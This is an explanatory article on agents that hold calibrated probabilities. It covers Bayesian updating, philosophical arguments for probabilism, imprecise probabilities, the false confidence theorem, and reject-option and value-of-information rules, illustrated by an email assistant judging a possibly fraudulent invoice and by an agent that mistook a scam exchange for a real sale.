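# Agents that hold calibrated probabilities, and how they can replace confident false answers

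## What it means for an agent to hold a probability

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as steering a car or answering a question. An agent nearly always has to choose before it knows everything relevant. One way to handle this is to have it hold probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly it believes each possibility and that guide what it does. The theory comes from philosophy and statistics and is older than the computer. It also applies to a newer problem, which is that language models, the programs behind chatbots, tend to state falsehoods with complete confidence.

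Suppose an email assistant handles the bills of a small company. An invoice arrives from a supplier the company has used for years. The amount looks about right, but a line at the bottom asks for payment into a new bank account. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, but fraudsters impersonating suppliers also send messages like this. The assistant therefore has two hypotheses, that the email is genuine and that it is not.

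The assistant could be a guessing agent, which picks the likelier hypothesis and then acts as though it were certain. Most invoices are genuine, so it pays. It is usually right, but when it is wrong the company loses the money. The assistant could instead be a refusing agent, which rejects anything doubtful. It pays no fraudsters, but it also rejects honest suppliers who have changed banks, and because a sufficiently nervous reader can find something doubtful in almost any email, a human ends up doing most of the work. A probabilistic agent records a probability for each hypothesis, such as 0.9 that the email is genuine and 0.1 that it is fraudulent, and keeps both numbers. It can then treat a $40 invoice differently from a $40,000 one. It can also call the supplier on the number already in the company's files and revise the 0.9 based on the answer, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for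 updating probabilities.

All three assistants may read the email equally well. The guessing agent has simply thrown away the 0.1 by the time it acts.

A mail-sorting agent made that mistake in April 2026. In the blog post *The Agent Never Had My Judgment*, a developer in Spain describes an email from a stranger who asked whether an exercise bike was still for sale. The developer had no such bike and recognized the scam within seconds, but replied "Yes £500" to see what would happen. Thirteen minutes later, the developer received a forged notice from Kijiji, a Canadian classifieds site, announcing a sale at 500 Canadian dollars. It linked to a site that did not belong to Kijiji, where "customer support" asked for card details in a chat window. The developer lost interest. Four days later the agent, having processed the same emails, listed a high-priority task for the day: "Ship exercise bike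 via Kijiji — buyer paid". The next morning it listed the task again, with steps for printing the label and arranging the pickup.

The agent's mistake was understandable, because its owner had answered yes and named a price, which looked like a sale in the emails. The post attributes the failure to missing background knowledge: the developer never sells anything on Kijiji and hadn't thought to write that down. That seems right but incomplete. The emails also gave grounds for doubt, such as a switch from pounds to dollars, and a link-checking tool that the developer was building rated the address as phishing with medium confidence, 5 out of 10. A task list entry like "buyer paid" doesn't record that uncertainty. If the agent had kept even a modest doubt, it could have asked its owner whether there was a bike. This is one person's account of one agent, so it doesn't show how common such errors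 are. The damage here was a false to-do entry, which the developer deleted, but the same error would have done more harm if the agent had had access to the bank account.

### Degrees of belief and how they can be wrong

When the assistant assigns 0.9 to "this email is genuine", the number describes the assistant's state of information rather than the email, which either is genuine or isn't. Philosophers call such a number a degree of belief or a *credence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of a person who is 70% sure they switched off the gas. Two assistants with access to different files may hold different credences about the same email without either having made a mistake.

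It may then seem that a credence can never be wrong. A single one hardly can, short of 0 or 1, but a long run of them can. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, rain ought to fall on about thirty of them. If it falls on sixty, the forecasts were poor, even though no one day refuted any of them. *Calibration* is this agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the condition as

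P(event | p̂ = q) = q for every q between 0 and 1,

where p̂ is the probability the forecaster announces: among all the occasions on which the forecaster announces q, the event happens a fraction q of the time. For the email assistant this means that, of the messages it rates at 0.9, about nine in ten should turn out to be genuine. (How to measure departures from this is a subject of its own.)

In question answering, the closest equivalent to paying a fraudster is a *hallucination*, a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, when asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's researchers. When asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates. At least two of the dates had to be false because they disagreed,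 but nothing in the answers warned a reader of that. The email assistant would also be hallucinating if it told the accounts department that the supplier had confirmed the new account when nobody had.

*Abstention* is declining to answer or act because confidence is too low. Examples are saying "I don't know" when asked for Kalai's birthday and leaving the invoice for a human to look at. A probabilistic agent can abstain only in some cases and state its reason, unlike the refusing agent, which abstains constantly, or the guessing agent, which never does.

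Whether an agent should abstain or look for more information depends partly on where its uncertainty comes from. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty that more information would remove. For example, the new account either belongs to the supplier or doesn't, and a phone call may reveal which. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is uncertainty that no available information can remove, such as the result of the next toss of a fair coin, or whether the next stranger to write to the company will be a crook. The type of uncertainty therefore depends on what information the agent can get. OpenAI's researchers imagine training a program to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. Any program would fail, because birthdays are essentially random and leave no pattern in the picture. The uncertainty is aleatoric for a program that has only photographs, but it becomes epistemic, and worth a search, if the program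 can consult the breeder's records.

### Next-word probabilities are something else

An assistant that reads email today will very likely run on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every *token*, which may be a fragment of a word). To write, it draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, of which there may be hundreds of billions, to make the text in a vast collection as probable as possible. As Aboulalaâ points out, a next-word probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often a word follows, and no term in the training objective refers to whether the resulting sentence is true. The probability therefore shouldn't be taken for a degree of belief in the sentence. Training does push the model towards calibration about which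 word comes next, but a model could be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still give a high probability to a falsehood that people often write.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives several reasons why the probability a language model assigns to a sentence can differ from the probability that the sentence is true. The simplest is wording. A model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads" receive different probabilities although they report the same event. Another reason is that people leave out what seems obvious when they write. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. A third is that the share of people who believe a claim is not the probability that it is true. If 10% of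 people in a survey thought the Earth was flat, a model that echoed the survey would tell one user in ten that it is flat.

If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, heads is the best prediction for every toss. A model that has learned to give the best answer should therefore put nearly all its probability on the word "heads". Anyone who reads that number as the chance of heads will be badly misled, even though the model has done what its training rewarded. Similarly, if one date of birth is more likely than any other for a person, a model trained for accuracy should give that date every time, even when its *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct, should be 20%.

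*Express Your Doubts* is a position paper, and Wagner and Abend acknowledge that much published work instead treats next-word probabilities as probabilities of events. Their argument leaves open whether next-word probabilities carry some information about truth, but it removes the presumption that they are the probabilities of events. If the model inside the email assistant gives "genuine" a probability of 0.9 as the next word after "This invoice is", that does not establish how likely the invoice is to be genuine.

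### Why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability

So far a degree of belief is only a number, so an agent could give 0.6 to both "genuine" and "not genuine". The rules of probability forbid this. They require that no degree of belief be below 0, that a certain truth get 1, and that when two hypotheses cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equal the sum of their separate probabilities. The probabilities of "genuine" and "not genuine" must therefore add up to 1. Philosophers have offered two main arguments for why an agent should follow these rules.

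The older one concerns betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". It treats a degree of belief as a price. An agent that believes something to degree 0.6 will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the thing is true and nothing otherwise, and will sell such a ticket for the same price. If a bookmaker sells the agent above one ticket on "genuine" and one on "not genuine", the agent pays $1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the truth about the email. If its beliefs added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets instead of selling them. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a theorem that bookmakers can construct one against any agent whose betting prices break the rules. The converse also holds, given suitable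 limits on the bets: bookmakers cannot construct one against an agent whose prices obey the rules. The argument needs the converse too, because obeying the rules would be no advantage if it left the agent just as exposed.

The main objection is that the loss is hypothetical. The agent can decline to bet. It may never meet a clever bookmaker, and a foolish one might take the other side of every ticket and give it a sure gain. An agent willing to take either of two bets may also be unwilling to take both, as when someone with $4 needs to keep $2 for the bus. These objections defeat the claim that breaking the rules must cost money. They are weaker against another reading of Ramsey, in which the lost 20 cents only illustrates an inconsistency: the two tickets together are equivalent to a dollar, and the agent has valued that dollar at $1.20. An assistant that pays bills is also in a worse position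 than the philosophers' bettor, because leaving an invoice unpaid has its own costs and some of the people who write to the assistant are trying to profit from its mistakes.

The philosopher James Joyce objected that a sure loss is a practical defect and doesn't show what is wrong with the beliefs *as beliefs*. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) judges beliefs by their accuracy instead of by the money they lose. It argues that a partial belief is more accurate the closer it is to full belief in a truth or to no belief in a falsehood. One way to score this is by squared distance, so that a belief of strength p incurs a penalty of (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. The penalties of separate beliefs add up. Here are four pairs of beliefs about the email, the last two with numbers from an example of Joyce's.

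| Belief in "genuine" and in "not genuine" | Penalty if genuine | Penalty if not genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The pair 0.6 and 0.6 is further from the truth than 0.5 and 0.5 whether or not the email is genuine, and the same is true of 0.6 and 0.2 compared with 0.7 and 0.3. In general, for every set of beliefs that breaks the rules, there is a set that follows them and is closer to the truth however things turn out. This is never the case for a set that already follows the rules. The result holds for a whole family of accuracy measures, including squared distance. An agent that cares about accuracy can therefore tell, without knowing anything about the email, that its rule-breaking beliefs are less accurate than they could be.

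Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have objected to this argument on the grounds that accuracy can conflict with evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trick coin that the agent knows has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. The agent believes "heads" to degree 0.7 and "tails" to degree 0.6, which breaks the rules. Some other pairs are closer to the truth by squared distance however the coin lands, but all of them change the belief in heads, which was the one number the agent had right. (The pairs that obey the rules put it between about 0.53 and 0.57.) The obvious repair, to 0.7 and 0.3, is not among them, because if the coin lands tails its squared distance from the truth is 0.98, compared with 0.65 for the original pair. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have both published replies. Even if the objection holds, it mostly limits what the argument can be used for.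 The agent can't tell which beliefs to adopt just from the fact that a better set exists, so it has to go back to the evidence. Obeying the rules is also a weak requirement, since an assistant that gave 0.99 to "genuine" and 0.01 to "not genuine" for every forged invoice it received would satisfy both arguments.

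## Listing the hypotheses and updating them on evidence

To tie its beliefs to evidence, an agent needs a list of hypotheses, a probability for each before it looks at the evidence (the *prior*), and a rule for working out the probabilities afterwards (the *posterior*). Bayes' rule does this, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 0.9 that the email is genuine and 0.1 that it is forged makes odds of 9 to 1. With G for genuine, F for forged and E for the evidence, the rule is

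P(G | E) / P(F | E) = P(G) / P(F) × P(E | G) / P(E | F).

In words, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the email is genuine than if it is forged. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that G and E are both true equals both P(G) × P(E | G) and P(E) × P(G | E), so these two products are equal. The same holds for F, and dividing the equation for G by the equation for F cancels P(E).

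Evidence that fits a hypothesis perfectly is still nearly useless if it fits the alternative almost as well. A genuine invoice carries the supplier's logo, but so does nearly every forged one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the logo hardly changes the odds that the invoice is genuine.

### The invoice worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant receives a request, under a known supplier's name, to pay into a new account, and that 90% of such requests are genuine and 10% are forged. The assistant then finds three clues. The message passes sender authentication, which checks that it came from a server authorized to send mail for the domain in its address. The invoice matches one of the company's open orders. The tone is urgent.

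| Clue | Probability if genuine | Probability if forged | Likelihood ratio | "Genuine" after this clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication passes | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.375 | 95.5% |
| Invoice matches an open order | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 99.4% |
| Tone is urgent | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 97.2% |

The odds come to 9 × 2.375 × 8 × 0.2 = 34.2 to 1, a probability of 34.2/35.2, or 97%. Taking the clues in a different sequence gives the same result. Forgers pass authentication fairly often here because they can register a domain one letter away from the supplier's and authenticate that. A pass therefore moves the odds much less than the matching order does.

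The 97% is wrong because "forged" doesn't cover every kind of fraud. A criminal may have broken into the supplier's real mailbox, in which case the message comes from the right server and its writer has read the correspondence about the order. Suppose the 10% prior consists of 8% for a forged email and 2% for a hijacked mailbox, and that the three clues have probabilities 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50 if the mailbox was hijacked. With more than two hypotheses, it is easier to multiply each prior by its likelihoods and then divide each product by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

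| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihoods multiplied | Prior × likelihoods | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.90 | 0.0760 | 0.06840 | 89% |
| Hijacked mailbox | 0.02 | 0.3325 | 0.00665 | 9% |
| Forged | 0.08 | 0.0200 | 0.00160 | 2% |

The assistant started with a 10% chance of fraud in both calculations and saw the same email, but it ended at almost 11% with the longer list and just under 3% with the shorter one. The shorter list led it to treat evidence against a stranger's forgery as evidence against fraud in general. A hijacked email is exactly as likely to pass authentication as a genuine one (the ratio is 1), the matching order barely helps tell them apart, and the urgent tone is evidence for hijacking.

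More evidence of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. If the email had also quoted last month's correspondence, the assistant with two hypotheses would have become even more confident. Updating cannot add the missing hypothesis either, because multiplying a probability of zero always gives zero. Someone has to think of hijacked mailboxes, and then a few lines of code can do the arithmetic, whether or not a language model would update in the same way. Whether 89% is enough to pay the invoice depends on what a mistake would cost.

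### Where the numbers come from

The best source for a prior is a record of similar cases. The company can count its past requests to change bank details and how many turned out to be genuine. Such records usually contain few cases, and they tend to overstate the share of genuine requests because undetected frauds are recorded as ordinary payments.

Statisticians call this way of estimating a prior from past cases *empirical Bayes*. A prior estimated from data still needs checking. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) used the method to estimate how far apart orbiting objects usually are when they pass close to each other. The fitted distribution had a mean of about 5.3 km, which they found surprisingly small and thought might come from numerical problems in the method.

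Giving every hypothesis the same probability when there are no records makes the result depend on how the hypotheses are divided. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) traces this *principle of indifference* back to Bayes and Laplace and notes that Keynes, who named it, also criticized it. In the email example, the three clues bring "genuine" to 79% if "genuine" and "forged" start at one half each, but to 18% if "genuine", "forged" and "hijacked" start at one third each. Although the assistant has learned nothing new about the email, fraud becomes more probable because it has been divided into two kinds.

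The assistant has only one email and three clues, so its prior will matter a great deal. People often defend rough priors by saying that enough data will outweigh them, but *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) answers that many researchers have only small samples.

Likelihoods can be guesses too, and a guess is easy to mistake for evidence once it is in the formula. The blog post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* takes its example from Rootclaim, a company that publishes probabilistic analyses of disputed questions. In Rootclaim's analysis of the origins of Covid-19, the strongest single piece of evidence was a feature of the virus's genome, which the company rated 20 times more probable if the virus came from a laboratory. That factor of 20 relied on a guess that laboratory researchers would have produced the feature 10% of the time. The post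 objects that the true frequency could be one in a thousand, which would make the factor 100 times too large.

The warning is sound, but a guess isn't always an error. Suppose the assistant thinks that forgers pass authentication either 20% or 60% of the time, and considers both equally likely. For one email, 40% is the right probability to use, because it is the average of the two. Over a thousand emails, the guess causes more trouble because it will be wrong in the same direction every time.

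### Overlapping clues and planted ones

Multiplying the three ratios assumed that the clues are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Among forged emails, for example, the urgent ones would match open orders as often as the calm ones do. Real clues often overlap. Suppose the assistant counts "urgent", "today" and "final notice" as three clues with a ratio of 0.2 each. In the calculation with two hypotheses, the probability that the email is genuine falls from 97% to 58%, although all three phrases reflect only the writer's hurry. Overlap can also make an email look more genuine than the evidence supports. Mail systems run several authentication checks, and a message that passes one will usually pass the others. The correct procedure is to estimate the probability of each new clue given the hypothesis *and* the clues already counted. If every hurried writer says "today", then "today" should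 not change the probability once "urgent" has been counted.

Early spam filters worked without accounting for this. In 1998 Mehran Sahami and colleagues described a filter that applied Bayes' rule to junk mail, and Paul Graham's essay "A Plan for Spam" (2002) made the idea popular. These filters learned from sorted mail how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary messages, then multiplied the ratios of those frequencies as though words occurred independently. The resulting probabilities tended to be too close to 0 or 1. This did little harm to the sorting, since a filter only has to put each message on the correct side of a threshold, but it would do a lot of harm if an assistant used the probabilities to decide on a $40,000 payment.

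Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. Unlike the weather, a fraudster may study the filter, so the likelihoods under "fraud" can change once the fraudster knows which clues count. Suppose a hijacker matches the invoice to an open order and writes calmly. The numbers above give a calm tone a probability of 0.9 if the email is genuine and 0.5 otherwise, so the assistant will put "genuine" at almost 99%. If its probabilities reflected that hijackers now always take this much care, it would say 97%. The chance of fraud more than doubles, from 1.3% to 3.2%, even though the email is the same. For each clue, it helps to ask how hard it would be for a fraudster to produce. Arranging to answer the telephone number that the company has had on file for years is much harder than writing politely.

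An agent can also deliberately update more cautiously. One method, *tempering*, raises every likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 ignores the evidence. Tempering gives some protection against counting overlapping clues twice. With a power of one half, it lowers the 97% from the calculation with two hypotheses to 95%. But it can also make an agent less wary of fraud. With three hypotheses, it raises "genuine" from 89% to 92%, because it weakens the clue that pointed to hijacking.

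Another method is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of". Suppose the assistant has never heard of hijacked mailboxes but sets aside 2% for the unknown, leaving 8% for forgery, and gives each clue a probability of 0.5 under the catch-all. It then reaches 94%, compared with 97% for the assistant that left hijacking out and 89% for the one that included it. The method's weakness is the 0.5s, because nobody can work out how probable an urgent tone is under a hypothesis with no content. Including a catch-all is still better than treating the list as complete.

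### Whether one number hides ignorance

An assistant may report the same 89% whether it learned its likelihoods from ten thousand logged cases or someone made them up. Some philosophers conclude that an agent with poor evidence shouldn't assign a single exact probability.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against using ranges of probability, but gives an example that supports them. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? There are no relevant statistics, and any exact answer, such as 54%, seems unjustified. It is natural to give a range instead, perhaps 10% to 80%.

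The usual way to make this exact is to represent belief as a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one distribution. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose that before the email arrives, the members of the assistant's committee all believe 90% of such requests are genuine, but they put the share of hijackings among the frauds anywhere from 5% to 50%. After the three clues, their probabilities that this one is genuine range from 80% to 95%. That range shows how much the answer depends on a share that nobody has measured, which the single figure of 89% did not show.

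A Bayesian can reply that one distribution already contains this information, because the assistant can put probabilities on the unknown share itself. If the average share is 20%, the assistant gets exactly 89% for this email. The spread around that average, which the 89% doesn't show, determines how fast it will learn from later cases. The blog post *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) answers that such a spread is still a definite judgment, and that an agent with conflicting evidence may have reason not to make one. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, but argues that a range is less arbitrary than a point.

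People's choices lend the committee some support. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If people simply maximize expected winnings, no single distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. A set of distributions in which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 can fit both if people also dislike unknown odds. The encyclopedia also reports a different explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people suspect whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds. Ordinary probabilities can represent that suspicion, which an assistant that reads strangers' invoices should also have.

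Elga objects that ranges of probabilities can permit choices that make no sense. Suppose an agent whose probability for rain runs from 10% to 80% is told it will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. But Bet A is attractive only if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B only if it is above 40%. Each bet is therefore attractive at some probabilities in the agent's range and unattractive at others. A rule that lets the agent choose freely in such cases allows it to refuse both bets. Elga also considers telling the agent to bet on the midpoint, 45%. That solves the problem but brings back the exact number that the range was meant to avoid.

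Isaac Levi, one of the philosophers Elga criticizes, accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. A less drastic reply is to let the agent judge the two bets together, since every member of the committee agrees that taking both is better than taking neither. The agent must then stick to its plan when the second bet arrives. That is awkward to ask of a person, whose beliefs about rain at that moment give no reason to prefer the plan, but a programmer can design an assistant to do it.

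A more practical problem with a very wide range is that it can stop the assistant from ever learning anything. If the committee includes priors arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, its posteriors will still run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 after any ordinary email. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, uses it to argue against the view that the set should include everything compatible with the evidence, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids it. A moderate range avoids the problem for the email assistant, but someone has to judge which priors to leave out. A range is therefore more useful as a test of how far the 89% would move under other reasonable assumptions than as a replacement for it.

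### The false confidence theorem

Statisticians have a mathematical version of the complaint, which grew out of work on satellites. Operators use noisy tracking data to calculate the probability that two objects will collide. When the data get bad enough, the possible positions spread over such a large area that only a sliver of it lies within the collision zone. Worse tracking then lowers the calculated probability of a collision and raises the probability of a safe miss.

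Carpenter and colleagues simulated two objects heading for a dead-centre collision, with a combined radius of 10 metres and a tracking error of 100 metres in each direction. With tracking that poor, the calculated probability of collision can never exceed about 0.5%. In 2% of 10,000 simulated predictions, it was below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing the danger. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) studied a similar case. Their two satellites collide if they pass within 2.00 units of each other, and the true distance is 1.99. As they added noise, the probability of a miss rose in the Bayesian calculation, which used a flat prior. Their own method, a *confidence distribution*, wrongly assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of the simulated datasets.

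Balch, Martin and Ferson, who started this debate, proved that the problem is a general one. Suppose that θ is the true value of some continuous quantity. The *false confidence theorem*, as Carmichael and Williams (2018) state it in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, holds that for any α and p between 0 and 1 there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

P(posterior probability of A ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p,

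where the outer probability is over the datasets that θ could produce. With α = 0.01 and p = 0.95, there is a false claim to which the agent will give at least 99% in at least 95% of datasets. This is true of any prior, provided the posterior density is bounded.

The proof of the false confidence theorem uses a very small interval around the true value. The claim that the value lies outside this interval is false, but the posterior gives it a high probability because the interval is so small. A reader commenting on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* objects that this is not a paradox. If you draw a tiny circle around a bullet hole, you would have been nearly certain before the shot that the bullet would land outside that circle. The reader similarly argues that satellite collisions are rare, so a low probability of collision is correct when you have hardly any information.

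In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) grants that it is in a sense obvious that such claims exist, but shows that larger and more interesting claims are also affected. In one example, a point in the plane has a true distance of 1 from the origin, and its position is measured with noise. With a flat prior, the false claim that the distance is greater than 1 always gets a posterior probability above 0.6. Carmichael and Williams find the worst cases where the quantity of interest is a nonlinear function of several unknowns, such as a product, a ratio or a distance. The theorem's proof may therefore be too trivial to cause alarm by itself, but the examples are still a concern.

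The better Bayesian reply is that the theorem measures how often an agent will be misled when one particular thing is true. An agent that meets a stream of cases can also be judged by how often it is right across all of them, and the two measures can give very different results. In the invented email numbers, a third of all hijacked emails pass authentication, match an order and sound calm, and the assistant gives each of these an almost 99% probability of being genuine. Among hijacked emails alone, that is false confidence. But if the priors and likelihoods are correct, almost 99% of all emails given that probability are genuine, and no other number would be better calibrated. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) gives a short proof that posteriors are calibrated when the prior and the likelihoods match the process that generates the cases. Martin accepts the condition too, writing in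 *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real.

Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the prior matches reality. Liu and colleagues treat false confidence as one example of a wrong prior. Because an analyst often can't tell how wrong the prior is, they recommend widening Bayesian intervals until they contain the true value often enough, whatever that value is. Martin would go further and drop the requirement that support for a claim and support for its negation add up to 1, so that an agent with bad data can give little support to either. But Carpenter and colleagues warn that if satellite operators reacted whenever a collision was compatible with the data, they would face an unacceptable number of false alarms. An email assistant built on the same principle would become more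 like the refusing agent.

The assistant has one advantage over the satellite operators, which is that requests for new bank details have a real base rate that the company can estimate. But the assistant can't confirm that estimate by simulation. If it draws imaginary emails from its own prior, updates on them and checks its posteriors, they will come out right whatever the prior is. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (2026) explains that such a check tests only whether a prior agrees with its own posterior, so a prior of 99% genuine would pass as easily as one of 90%. Somebody has to phone suppliers and record their answers to find out which is closer to the truth.

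## Choosing whether to act, check or decline

After the three clues, the email assistant gives "genuine" a probability of 89%. Whether it should pay depends on what is at stake. Suppose that paying a genuine invoice promptly earns the company a $100 discount, that paying a fraudster loses $10,000, and that leaving the invoice unpaid neither gains nor loses anything. (Like the probabilities, these figures are only for illustration.)

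Decision theorists usually compare actions by *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Let p be the probability that an action is right, G the gain if it is right and L the loss if it is wrong. Acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average and declining is worth 0, so the agent should act only if pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

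p > L / (L + G).

For the invoice, the threshold is 10,000/10,100, or about 99%. The assistant's probability is only 89% (89.24% before rounding), so paying would lose about $987 on average. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. It is 50% when they are equal and 90% when the loss is nine times the gain. The guessing agent in effect uses a threshold of 50%, as though a fraud cost no more than a missed discount. In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, L is zero, so a candidate should always guess.

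This is a form of *Chow's rule*, which Chow published in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the rule in terms of the costs of errors and rejections. The system should answer only when the expected cost of its answer is below the cost of rejecting. Compared with the best outcome, a gain of $100, declining costs $100 and paying a fraudster costs $10,100. Paying has a lower expected cost than declining only if the chance of fraud is below 100/10,100, or about 1%, which matches the earlier 99% threshold.

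To follow this rule, an agent only has to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Whether the right figure is 89%, 95% or 98%, the assistant should not pay at once. Precision matters more near 99%. The calmly written email that matched an open order had a probability of 98.7%, just below the threshold, and paying at once would lose $31 on average.

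### What a phone call is worth

The assistant can also have someone call the supplier on the number in the company's files. Suppose the call costs $10 in staff time and always establishes whether the invoice is genuine. The company then pays only if it is, so calling is worth 0.892 × $100 − $10, or about $79. The last column of the table shows what changes if the bank can reverse a payment, so that an error costs only $10.

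| Action | Expected value if an error costs $10,000 | Expected value if an error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | −$987 | +$88 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |
| Call, then decide | +$79 | +$79 |

The assistant is equally unsure about the email in both columns, but it should call in one and pay at once in the other. The difference is in the *value of information*, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for a question q as

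VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b after answer y) − V(b),

where b is the agent's current belief, V is the expected value of the best action under a given belief, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. If an error costs $10,000, the best action without the call is to decline, for $0, and with the answer in hand the company can expect $89. The information is worth $89 and costs $10. If the bank can reverse the payment, the company can already expect $88 by paying at once, so the same answer is worth about $1.

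A check that gives a certain answer is worth the smaller of pG, the expected gain an agent would miss by declining, and (1 − p)L, the expected loss it would risk by acting. With an error costing $10,000, a $10 call is worthwhile whenever the probability of "genuine" is between 10% and 99.9%. The assistant should decline without calling below that range and pay without calling above it. Doctors use the same scheme. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds from the reliability and risks of a test and the benefits and risks of a treatment. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

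Reversal has to be very reliable before it can replace the call. If a failed reversal cost the company the full $10,000, paying first would be better than calling only if the bank recovered the money more than 99% of the time. Someone also has to notice the fraud while the bank can still reverse the payment.

Trying a plan and correcting it can replace some questions when the repair is easy. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as agents on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. A simulated operator held facts missing from the agent's records, for instance that one driver had to be back by 10:00. The agent could ask questions before submitting a plan and revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejected it. Each plan received a loss from 0 (best) to 1 (unworkable). One model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked only 0.6 questions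 per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. On the easy and medium tasks, the other three models finished with average losses of at most 0.13, but on most of the large tasks all four models' average losses stayed above 0.75. However, the final score ignored any harm a failed first plan would have done. The recoveries did not depend on unusually helpful feedback. The simulated operator was modelled on human operators, and it left out the fact needed to correct a wrong plan in 48% of its replies, compared with 43% for people.

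### Free evidence and its limits

A check that uses no resources can't lower the expected value of the agent's decision. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the proof depends on the order of choosing and averaging. Without the check, the agent chooses one action and averages its value over the possible answers. With the check, it chooses the best action for each answer, then averages the values of those actions. The second average can't be lower, because the agent could choose the same action whatever the answer. It is higher only if some possible answer would lead to a different choice.

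The proof assumes that the check leaves the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it still works. The assistant would make a similar mistake if it replied to the suspicious email to ask whether it was genuine, since the reply might warn the fraudster. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to update correctly and then act on the result. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not generalize to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing decision rules. An agent that uses the committee of probability distributions described earlier may therefore have reason to turn down free evidence, which counts against using the committee to make the final choice.

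### Imperfect checks and several questions

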